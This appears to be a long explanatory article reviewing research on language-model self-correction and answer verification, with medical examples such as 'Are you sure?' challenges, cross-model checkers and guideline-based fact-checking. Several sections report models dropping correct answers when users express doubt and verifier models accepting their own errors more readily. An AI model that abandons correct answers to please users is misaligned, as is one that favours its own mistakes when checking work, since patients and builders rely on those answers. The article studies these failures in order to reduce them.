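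Gemini 3 Pro Preview stands out more for its keep rate. On the open-ended questions, it kept 99.5% of its right answers, while DeepSeek V3.1 kept 93% and the other three about 75%. Revision raised Gemini's score on these questions from 80.9% to 82.3%. A model with high accuracy needs a keep rate like this to gain from revision. Stronger models have appeared since, and if they follow the same pattern, a second pass will seldom harm or help them much.

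Reasoning models, which already check their work before answering, differ in how well they revise. In Zhang's data, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output corrected 130 wrong maths answers and changed 44 right ones to wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started with 1,220 of 1,319 right, corrected 27 and made 31 wrong. About half of its first attempts had hit a length limit before it finished reasoning, so this was hardly a fair test of revising a fully reasoned answer. In other cases, the same limit can make revision look more effective than it is, because a second pass gives a model that was cut off more room to reason.

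*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* also asked the models whether each wrong solution was right, separately from asking them to correct it. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 errors (10%) but corrected 43. It must have corrected many of the errors it missed by working through the problem again. If it had revised only the answers it judged wrong, as with the "satisfied" signal, those errors would have remained. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions wrong but corrected 27%. The researcher showed it only wrong solutions, so the 82% might reflect an ability to detect errors or just a tendency to call any solution wrong.

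Hints about where the mistake was, which came from the models themselves, did not reliably help. They cut GPT-3.5's repair rate from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. According to the abstract, hints hurt every model, but in the results table DeepSeek-Chat improved from five repairs to eight. A critique that points to the wrong step can evidently make a model less likely to repair its answer than no critique would.

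### Errors a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these two causes by putting the same error in two places and keeping everything else identical. In one version, the error appeared in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. In the other, the error appeared in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply.

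Tsui tested 14 open models without built-in reasoning on trivial questions, maths solutions with planted errors and maths solutions with real model errors. A model's blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that disappears when the error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time with the error in the user's message and 28% of the time with the error in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

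The blind spot likely comes from the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example conversations that developers use to teach models how to respond. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, it contained 30 and 170. People who write model answers usually delete their false starts, so the training data includes few examples of someone noticing a mistake and correcting it. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

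Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training. This has limited practical use because most commercial services don't let a user write the beginning of the model's reply. Tsui also tried the word only after errors, so the result doesn't show how it affects right answers.

The most relevant figures for a pipeline come from errors that models made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui showed models such errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Planted errors are often ones a model would never make, and it detects them immediately when they are presented as someone else's. It fails to detect most of its natural errors wherever they appear. Presenting the draft in a new message is still sensible because it takes no extra work, and the review prompt from Zhan and colleagues already does it. A builder can expect it to catch roughly one error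 in ten or twenty. Whether models also actively prefer their own errors is a separate question that affects the choice of checker.

### Multiple choice and free text

Nearly all of these results come from questions answered with a letter, a number, or yes or no, while a doctor or lawyer usually wants a few paragraphs. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* compared the two by giving six models the same questions in both formats, for up to five rounds. One set of questions asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other invites common misconceptions.

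The paper suggests that multiple-choice answers changed so little because a new explanation seldom overturns a first choice that had a clear lead over the other options, whether that choice was right or wrong. In free text, the model rewrites the whole answer, so it can add a missing fact or remove a false one, but it can also change or drop parts that were correct.

The risk that a rewrite damages a correct answer grows with the answer's length. Suppose an answer contains ten correct statements, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of damaging each of them. The chance that all ten survive is about 90% after one rewrite and 61% after five. The free-text answers in the experiment were short, so repeated rewriting could damage a page of treatment advice faster.

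The revised answers were better as multiple choice on the pronoun questions and as free text on the misconception questions. In the data from Stav and colleagues, all five models improved on the open-ended part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, while two got slightly worse on the multiple-choice part. But the two parts contain different tasks, so the format may not be the reason for the difference.

Answers to multiple-choice questions are also stable only under a suitable prompt. GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options on that test often look somewhat relevant. A model told to find problems with its answer therefore has a ready alternative to switch to. If a builder tests a system on exam questions but deploys it to write paragraphs, the keep rate from the exam may be far too high or far too low.

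### "Are you sure?"

Some people skip the critique prompt and ask the model whether it is sure. The question contains no information about the answer, but the model may treat it as a hint that something is wrong.

*Are You Sure?* reports 67,640 conversations in which a user challenged the model's answer, covering ten models from 2023 and seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording. Accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points after "Are you sure?", by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?", and by 22.8 after a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. The largest drop among the tasks was 30.1 points, on yes-or-no legal questions about consumer contracts.

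The models were better than chance at choosing which answers to change. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But 88% of its answers were right to begin with, so in every 100 answers it would spoil about nine right ones and correct at most about four wrong ones. This roughly accounts for the 6.4-point drop in its accuracy.

An early medical study, *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments*, asked the models to reconsider their answers to 80 questions about ethics and communication from US medical licensing material, to see whether a changed answer might indicate uncertainty. Alohali, Almusaeeb and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on 40 questions with five models in *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 kept all their answers, including the wrong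 ones. The early reasoning model o1-preview changed 12 answers, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 77.5%.

Three-quarters of the answers that o1-preview changed ended up wrong. Together with its scores, this implies that it corrected three of its four errors and spoiled eight of its 36 right answers. That 75% repair rate is higher than almost any in the studies of full critique prompts, but the model's score still fell from 36 to 31 out of 40. The final version of o1 scored 39 out of 40 and changed none of its answers.

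A larger test suggests that the effect on accuracy is small in either direction. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen each changed between 4% and 8% of their answers to 376 exam questions when asked "Are you sure?". DeepSeek ended with one more correct answer, Qwen with one fewer, and ChatGPT and Grok with two fewer each.

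Asking a model to reconsider may do more harm when it is diagnosing from written cases than when it is answering exam questions. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) summarises an evaluation of ten models on clinical vignettes, which appears to come from "Too agreeable to be accurate?" by Samsel and colleagues. When the models were asked "Are you sure?" and given no new clinical information, overall diagnostic accuracy fell, with more answers changing from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The summary doesn't report how far accuracy fell, so it isn't enough to establish how the vignettes compare with the exam questions.

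Giving in to a user's doubt is close to what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under growing pressure in medical conversations and found that Google's Gemini models resisted best. The choice of model may matter less than the type of question. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that models gave in on 16.6% of trials about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other kinds of medical question. A high-risk question multiplied the odds of giving in by about 16, while a high-risk model multiplied them by 5.6. A builder who tests a challenge prompt only on diagnosis questions could therefore miss the subject where it does the most harm.

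A revision step needs to keep correct answers and fix wrong ones, but tests of this kind usually measure only the first. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), for example, counts only cases that the model first diagnosed correctly, and records a failure if the model abandons the diagnosis under pressure at any point. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would never correct an error.

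### When to use it, how to word it and how many rounds

Self-critique is worth trying when the model can check its draft against the prompt or for internal errors. For example, it can check whether the answer covers every part of the question, conflicts with the patient's stated allergies, contains arithmetic mistakes or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasoning. The evidence gives little reason to use self-critique for recalled facts, such as a drug's maximum dose or the holding of a court case, or for yes-or-no readings of a passage, because the model is then mostly comparing its first opinion with its second.

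Before adding a revision step, a builder should improve the first prompt and give the model enough room to finish its reasoning. In Zhang's largest gain on maths, Llama-3.1-8B rose by 25.5 points, but from only 17.4%, which is very low for that model on school maths. The first prompt or a length limit was probably holding it back, and fixing that would have been cheaper than a second call. Revision also made 19% of the model's few correct answers wrong.

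No revision prompt has worked best on every task. Zhang compared five on BoolQ with 11 models, using the same drafts each time. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change made more additional right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts with Llama-2, which started at 62% on maths and 64% on CommonSenseQA. "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation" lowered accuracy least on maths, to 58% after one round, but most on CommonSenseQA, to 24%.

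A cautious prompt would present the draft as a proposed answer that may be right or wrong, without wording that sounds like disapproval. It would ask the model to point to a specific false statement or faulty step, and to change the answer only if it finds one. This design is an inference from the results above, so a builder should test it on the questions the system will face and record how many answers change as well as the score. A very high rate of change is a warning sign. In a word game that Stav and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

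One round of revision is a sensible default. On 200 maths questions, GPT-4 had a net eight fewer correct answers after the first round and five fewer again after the second. Later rounds brought no gains in the medical loops. The case for stopping early is stronger for written answers because they may drift. The best argument for more rounds is that GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku kept correcting maths errors into the third, but that test included only answers that were wrong to begin with, so it could not show whether revision would also spoil correct ones. If the reviewer still objects after one revision, a third opinion from the same model is unlikely to resolve the disagreement, which is itself a reason to look the answer up or show it to a person.

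## Choosing the checker and designing the check

In a pipeline with separate drafting and checking steps, the checker can be the model that wrote the draft, another model from the same family, or a model from another developer. The builder chooses the checker and decides what it sees and what it must do before it gives a verdict.

### Verifier gain

Verifier gain is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all drafts. It measures how much a checker improves the answers that reach the user.

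Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 71% of the wrong ones. It accepts 76 right answers and about 14 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 4 percentage points over the original drafts. If it accepted only 20% of the wrong drafts, 4 wrong answers would get through, and 95% of the accepted answers would be right, a gain of 15 points.

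Accepting more of the right drafts would help far less. A verifier that accepted all 80 but still accepted 71% of the wrong drafts would reach only 85%.

The reason is clearer in terms of odds: at 80% accuracy, there are four right drafts for every wrong one. The verifier multiplies that ratio by the share of right drafts it accepts, divided by the share of wrong drafts it accepts. In the first case, 95/71 is about 1.3, so the ratio rises from 4 to 5.4. In the second, 95/20 is 4.75, so the ratio rises to 19.

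The share of correct verdicts can be misleading. In this example, a verifier that accepted every draft would judge 80 of the 100 correctly but have no gain. The verifier that accepts 71% of wrong drafts judges 82 correctly, which is barely better than accepting every draft.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use verifier gain to forecast how much a system improves when it keeps drawing new drafts until the verifier accepts one. They tested the forecast on all 144 pairings of 12 open models, with up to ten drafts per problem. Pairings with higher forecasts improved more, and the forecasts matched the results more closely after ten drafts than after three.

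The forecast can fail when a model gets some questions wrong every time. Suppose all 20 wrong drafts answer such questions. Each new draft is also wrong and has a 20% chance of acceptance, so the checker accepts a wrong answer after about five attempts on average. Every question ends up with an accepted answer, but only 80% of those answers are right. The system reaches 95% only if it withholds the rejected drafts or sends them to a person.

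### The same model, a relative or an outsider

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions. They compared how well models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Checking helped least when models judged their own answers and most when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

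Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models had already caught the errors they could catch, so they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases are a crude sign of checking, but a comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training also fits the explanation. The training made the models better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but less useful for checking their own.

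The verifier also accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to those of the model it was checking. To measure similarity, the researchers used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and compared the solutions that different models wrote to the same problems. Using a different model as the verifier helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and many models share some errors.

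The benefit also depends on the type of question. Gains were larger for maths, logic problems and sudoku than for questions about facts. A different model may give the correct drug dose when the first model gets it wrong, but it is still answering from memory, so it can't replace a check against a reliable document.

These results don't show that every outside model verifies answers better than the model that wrote them. Each verifier's score for other families averages all the models it checked, and for a strong verifier most of those were weaker. Weaker models make more errors, and those errors may be easier to spot. But if a builder already uses the best available model to write drafts, an outside verifier will probably be weaker than the writer.

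A small experiment with commercial models separates these effects a little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google reviewed them in new conversations. One review by Claude and one by an outside model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

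However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outsider, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outsider, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude and the outsiders did find partly different errors. Of the errors that Claude or an outsider found, both found about 41%, compared with 52% for two reviews by the same model.

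Two weaknesses in the study affect this comparison. The raw outputs of Claude's reviews no longer exist, and Song discarded one set because its origin was uncertain. The errors were also planted rather than made by Claude itself, so the experiment may understate an outside checker's advantage in catching a model's natural errors.

The best candidate for the checker is a model from another family that is about as capable as the one writing the drafts. If the only available model from another family is much weaker, the builder should compare it with self-verification by having it and the drafting model judge the same drafts, using questions with known answers. One round of verdicts is enough to calculate each checker's gain.

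### Answering check questions apart from the draft

A checker that sees the draft may simply repeat its claims. Chain-of-Verification, an early method for avoiding this, comes from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It uses the same model throughout but controls what the model sees at each step. Their example asks for politicians born in New York:

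1. The model writes a draft, which lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg among others.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions without seeing the draft. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a new list, which keeps Trump and leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

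The researchers tested several versions with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. On simple list questions like this one, the best version cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, and the share of names that were right rose from 17% to 36%. But the average number of right names also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. That loss could be a serious fault in a list of drug interactions, where leaving out a true item may be as harmful as including a false one.

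The trade-off was better for short biographies. The share of facts that an automatic checker judged correct rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That works out to a drop from about 7.3 to 3.5 wrong facts per biography, while correct facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

On the biographies, hiding the draft while the model answered its check questions helped, but explicitly comparing the answers with the draft helped more. When the model wrote and answered the questions in a single prompt that included the draft, the score was 60.8%. Answering each question in a separate prompt without the draft raised it to 63.7%, and adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%.

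The wording of the questions made a smaller difference. On a harder set of 55 list questions, lists were 22% right after checking with open questions and 19% right after checking with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. For a medical draft, "What is the maximum daily dose of this drug?" is therefore a safer check than "Is the maximum daily dose 6 grams?"

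The method relies on the model knowing things that it failed to use in the draft. Only about 17% of the names Llama listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. If the model has learned a false dose, it will probably give that dose in both the draft and the check, and the comparison will find no conflict. The experiments did not include a search tool, though the researchers suggested adding one to the third step.

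### Reasoning back from a diagnosis

Another way to change the question is to reverse it. *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Dual-Inf, a method that checks a list of possible diagnoses by asking what each one would normally look like.

Suppose a patient's notes describe sudden chest pain, breathlessness and weak breath sounds on one side. Given these findings, a language model suggests a collapsed lung and a heart attack, and lists the findings that support each. A second prompt contains only the two diagnoses, and the model lists their typical symptoms and test results from memory. With a third prompt, the model compares this information with the notes, removes faulty explanations and adds missing ones. If fewer than three explanations support a diagnosis, the system marks it as low-confidence and runs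 the first prompt again to reconsider it, for up to five rounds.

Here all three findings support a collapsed lung, while only the pain and breathlessness support a heart attack, so the system would mark the heart attack for reconsideration. That is reasonable given the evidence, but a doctor would still want to rule out a heart attack because missing one is so dangerous. Counting explanations doesn't measure how strongly each one points to a disease or how much harm a missed diagnosis would do.

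The researchers tested the method on 560 clinical notes from medical exercises, for which doctors had written lists of diagnoses and explanations. With GPT-4, Dual-Inf had a diagnostic accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 47.2% for self-consistency with five samples. Its explanations matched the doctors' 44.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for self-consistency. Dual-Inf also did better than self-consistency when each was used with the three other models tested.

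The two methods used different amounts of computing. Self-consistency used five reasoning paths per case, whereas Dual-Inf ran three prompts per round for up to five rounds, and most cases went through more than one round. Some of the gain may come from the extra computing. The threshold of three is also demanding, since the doctors gave an average of only 3.1 explanations per diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues warn that the symptoms the model lists for a disease may be false, because they come from what it learned in training. If a model has wrongly learned that a disease causes a rash, it may suggest that disease because the patient has a rash, then list the rash as a typical symptom, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis. Looking up the typical findings in a medical reference would remove this weakness without changing the rest of the design.

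### Small models checking medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined self-verification in much more detail. It tested six open models that can read images, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about medical images such as X-rays and tissue slides. Each model answered the questions. In a new conversation, the same model then saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

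On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the share of wrong answers they accepted was larger than the share of right answers they rejected.

The models might have been lenient with all answers, not only their own. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling them which model had written each answer. The analysis of the resulting 122,364 verdicts allowed for some models being more lenient than others and some making more convincing errors.

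Every model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher. For example, a model that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of comparable errors of its own if the odds were 2.3 times higher, and about 93% if they were 8.5 times higher.

Models also tend to prefer their own right answers, so a follow-up experiment compared that preference with the one for their own wrong answers. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Results varied a lot between models, and two of the six had a stronger preference for their own right answers, though one only slightly. The preference for their own errors is well established for these six models, but the evidence that it goes beyond a general preference for their own answers depends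 on the average across models.

### Why a second look repeated the error

In a sample of wrong answers, hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again reproduced the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. By a stricter count, only 125 out of 1,503 new answers (8.3%) were right.

This result does not contradict Chain-of-Verification. Asking where one politician was born is a different and easier task than listing politicians born in a city. Here, the model had to answer the same question about the same image, so whatever had misled it before could mislead it again. Hiding the draft prevents the model from copying it but doesn't give the model a new way to find the error.

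Another possible explanation is that the verifiers were ignoring the image. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar one available, normally from the same question set and the same type of task. The verifiers still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80% of the right ones. The change altered some verdicts, so the verifiers evidently used the image to some extent, but the image did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This test is limited because a very similar image may show the same disease. In a smaller experiment, marking the relevant region or cropping the image to it did not reliably help.

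Giving models a fact that settled the question did help. In one experiment, five models judged whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were correct in 48% of attempts without extra information, 44% when told the region's position along the irrelevant axis, and 57% when told its position along the relevant one. A person told the relevant position would hardly ever get such a question wrong, so these models had trouble using evidence as well as finding it.

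The errors also persisted through repeated rounds. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which the answering model received the verifier's verdict and explanation, then tried again. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and accepted by the verifier. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

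### MirageCheck on one X-ray

The proposed remedy, MirageCheck, turns a disagreement between two answers into a small question that can be answered by looking at the image. The same model performs every step, in separate conversations that each leave out some of the information. Only answers that have passed an ordinary check go through MirageCheck.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid around the patient's right lung. Asked which lung has the fluid, the model answers "left", and its own check accepts that answer. The process then has three stages:

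1. **Contrast.** The model answers the original question again without seeing the draft, and this time says "right". It then sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart: "On which side of the image does a white area hide the bottom of the lung?"
2. **Measure.** In a new conversation, the model sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It writes down "the left side of the image".
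3. **Bind.** Another conversation shows the model this observation and the two answers in random order, without saying which was the draft. By convention, a chest X-ray shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the left side of the image is the patient's right. The observation supports "right", and MirageCheck withdraws its acceptance of the draft.

MirageCheck uses the observation to choose between the two answers, so the second answer doesn't count against the draft merely by disagreeing with it. If the draft had said "right" and the new answer "left", the same observation would have supported the draft, and MirageCheck would have kept it. Each stage can still fail. For example, a model that failed to apply the convention for X-rays would match the correct observation to the wrong answer.

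### What the remedy gained and cost

MirageCheck cut the share of wrong answers that the models accepted from 71.0% to 44.8%. The strongest competing method, which has the model describe the relevant parts of the image before it sees the proposed answer, cut it to 59.4%. The table's false rejection rates are calculated from the published averages. The last column applies both rates assuming that 80% of the drafts are right, far above these models' actual accuracy.

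| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy of accepted answers if drafts are 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 71% | 19% | 82% |
| Describe the image first | 59% | 26% | 83% |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 36% | 85% |

If 80 of 100 answers are right, MirageCheck would raise the gain from about 2 points to 5. It would also reject about 28 of the right answers, compared with 15 for the ordinary check.

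MirageCheck did more than make the models accept fewer answers. On one question set, PMC-VQA, randomly changing as many acceptances to rejections as MirageCheck did lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. Rejecting any draft that disagreed with a fresh solution raised it to 58.2%, and the full MirageCheck method raised it to 64.2%.

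The researchers also tested whether extra computing explained MirageCheck's advantage. MirageCheck needs about nine model requests per question, so they compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary checks. The vote accepted far more wrong answers than MirageCheck did, but it was a weak baseline. They ran the checks at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the nine checks would usually give the same verdict.

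The neutral, targeted question seems to matter more than hiding information from the model. On one question set, removing the Contrast stage raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 53% to 72%. Letting the model see both answers while it examined the image raised the share by 3 points, and revealing which answer was the draft during the Bind stage raised it by about 1 point, which could be chance. A builder who wants a cheaper version could probably hide less from the model before giving up the question.

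The benefits of MirageCheck were uneven. On MedXpert-QA, balanced accuracy was about 52% with or without it, so the stricter verdicts did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Over the five-round loop, average accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 41.3% with MirageCheck but fell to 38.6% with the ordinary check. MirageCheck therefore prevented this decline, but it did not correct more answers than it spoiled. It also reduced the share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at some point from 87.7% to 42.7% on average, although for MedGemma, a medical model, that share rose on three of the five question sets.

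### Stronger models and written questions

The 71% figure is probably too pessimistic for a leading model checking a written answer. The six models were small and answered only about 41% of the questions correctly in the loop experiment. Images also added to the difficulty. Jin and colleagues found that five models accepted their own wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on everyday ones. A written case may state the deciding fact that a model would have to recognise in an image.

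*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on stronger models. It tests checkers on proofs for recent olympiad-level maths problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 step-by-step solutions, and human experts graded all 1,860 steps. The published rates imply that only 42 of the solutions (21%) were correct throughout.

GPT-5 was the best of the 29 checkers. It accepted 36 of the 42 right solutions and 10 of the 158 wrong ones, so 78% of the solutions it accepted were right, compared with 21% of all solutions, a gain of 57 points. The older GPT-4.1 accepted 41 right solutions and 126 wrong ones, for a gain of less than 4 points. The weak checkers failed in the same way as the small image models, by accepting nearly everything. GPT-5 avoided this, so a high false acceptance rate isn't inevitable, even on difficult material.

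The results on self-checking are mixed. Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, which looks like favouritism. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own work than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's work, so Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to spot. Pandit and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was the more reliable judge of its own solutions. Unlike the analysis of the image models, their comparison doesn't separate favouritism from the difficulty of the errors, so it can't show whether frontier models share the image models' preference for their own mistakes.

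All three models were usually more accurate at judging their own steps than at writing them. This is an encouraging sign that checking was easier than solving, but it is a weak test, because a model that approved every step would be equally accurate at both.

In the maths results, giving the open model gpt-oss-120B more room to reason raised its score as a checker from 61.5 to 74.6 on a 100-point scale that rewards both accepting right steps and catching wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over many quick checks barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. A builder with a fixed budget should probably try one careful check before trying several quick ones.

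Asking a checker for a verdict on every step can work better than asking it for the first mistake. Gemini's balanced accuracy in locating the first error was 52.5% when it was asked directly and 66.1% when the researchers inferred the location from its verdicts on each step. GPT-5 improved from 70.6% to 76.7%. Some weaker models did worse with step-by-step verdicts on a measure that penalises lopsided verdicts, so builders need to try both forms with their own checker.

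This kind of check can be easier if the model writes its draft in separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models limit each reasoning step to a single observation, calculation or deduction. They then prompted the model to find the first step that the problem and the earlier steps do not justify, without solving the problem again. The system keeps everything before that step and has the model continue from there.

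Samanta and colleagues tested this method on maths, science and everyday reasoning. When an answer key identified the wrong solutions, the method corrected 34% more of them than the same procedure did on ordinary, continuous reasoning. Without the key, it matched or beat methods that rewrite the whole answer. Keeping the sound part of a long medical answer could reduce the risk that revision damages correct statements, but the method does not protect a right answer that the checker wrongly rejects.

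A checker can test much of a proof against the problem and the earlier steps, but it often can't test a drug dose that way. GPT-5's success on proofs is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a wrong dose.

The idea behind MirageCheck could still work for text, though Jin and colleagues tested it only on images. Suppose one answer recommends the blood thinner apixaban and another recommends warfarin. A useful contrast question would be "Does the patient have a mechanical heart valve?", because apixaban is unsuitable for people with one. A model that sees only the patient's notes can answer that question reliably if the notes mention the valve. Using the answer to choose the right drug is harder, because it also requires knowing the rule about apixaban. A model that has learned the rule wrongly will fail at this step however well it reads the notes, so the checker needs a prescribing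 guide.

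## Checking claims against documents and databases

A prescribing guide helps only if the pipeline finds the right passage and reads it correctly. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a typical system of this kind for cancer medicine, with treatment guidelines as its collection of documents. It works in five steps:

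1. The model drafts an answer using the seven guideline passages that best match the question.
2. It splits the draft into atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. A typical answer contains seven.
3. The system runs a new search for each fact, and the model labels the fact true or false using the passages found.
4. The model rewrites each false fact and checks it again, up to three times.
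5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected facts.

Searching again caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than reusing the passages from the first step. The system also counts the user's question as a source, because no guideline can confirm a particular patient's age or test results. It links each fact to a guideline passage so a doctor can read the original. In a test of these links, the model's first choice was the right passage 75% of the time.

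### Splitting the draft into claims

Splitting an answer into short statements makes it easier to check, but can remove the context that determines whether each statement is true. For example, "Because your kidneys are working poorly, you should take half the usual dose" becomes "Your kidneys are working poorly" and "You should take half the usual dose." A checker can't confirm the second statement in a reference book without knowing about the kidneys.

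*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested larger units than atomic facts, called snippets, which keep related clauses together, such as a lab result and its normal range. Annotators grouped 5,755 atomic facts from 276 medical answers into 2,524 snippets, and six models judged both versions from memory. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a checker catches most false statements and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.4's F1 score was 0.32 on atomic facts and 0.43 on snippets, and the other five models also did better on snippets.

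When GPT-5.4 did the grouping instead of people, its score as a checker stayed at 0.43, but four of the other models scored lower than they had on atomic facts. Snippets therefore suit a pipeline with a strong checker. Even 0.43 is low, since a checker would get that score if it caught 43% of the false statements and was right in 43% of its objections.

### Judging whether a passage supports a claim

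A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) uses three verdicts: the evidence entails the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. Neutral means that the claim could be true or false given the evidence.

Suppose a draft contains the claim "Adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours." A search might find any of these passages:

| Passage | Verdict | Reason |
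|---|---|---|
| "For pain, adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every four to six hours." | Entails | Six hours is within the stated interval |
| "Ibuprofen relieves pain and lowers fever." | Neutral | The passage gives no dose |
| "Without medical advice, adults should take no more than 1,200 mg of ibuprofen in 24 hours." | Contradicts, for people treating themselves | Four doses a day come to 1,600 mg |
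| "The dose of ibuprofen is 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight." | Neutral | 400 mg is in this range only for someone weighing 40–80 kg, and the passage gives no interval |

The passage about pain and the one about the daily limit can both be true, because doctors may prescribe more than people should take on their own. A checker that found only the passage about pain would approve the claim, and one that found only the daily limit might reject it. The best revision would keep the dose and add the daily limit for people without a prescription. The passage with a dose per kilogram is based on an example in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which found that such mismatches cause many errors even when the search finds the right topic.

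A system that allows only "true" and "false" has no good label for passages that neither support nor contradict a claim. The prompt in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) offers five verdicts, including one for insufficient evidence and one for mixed evidence. Under this prompt, the checker must ignore outside knowledge and copy a quotation from each passage character for character. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the passage, though the checker may still have misread it.

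### Results on medical questions

Vladika and colleagues tested their system with GPT-4o on 215 questions, and people assessed every answer.

| Question set | Questions | False facts caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 50 | 78% | 20% | 8% |
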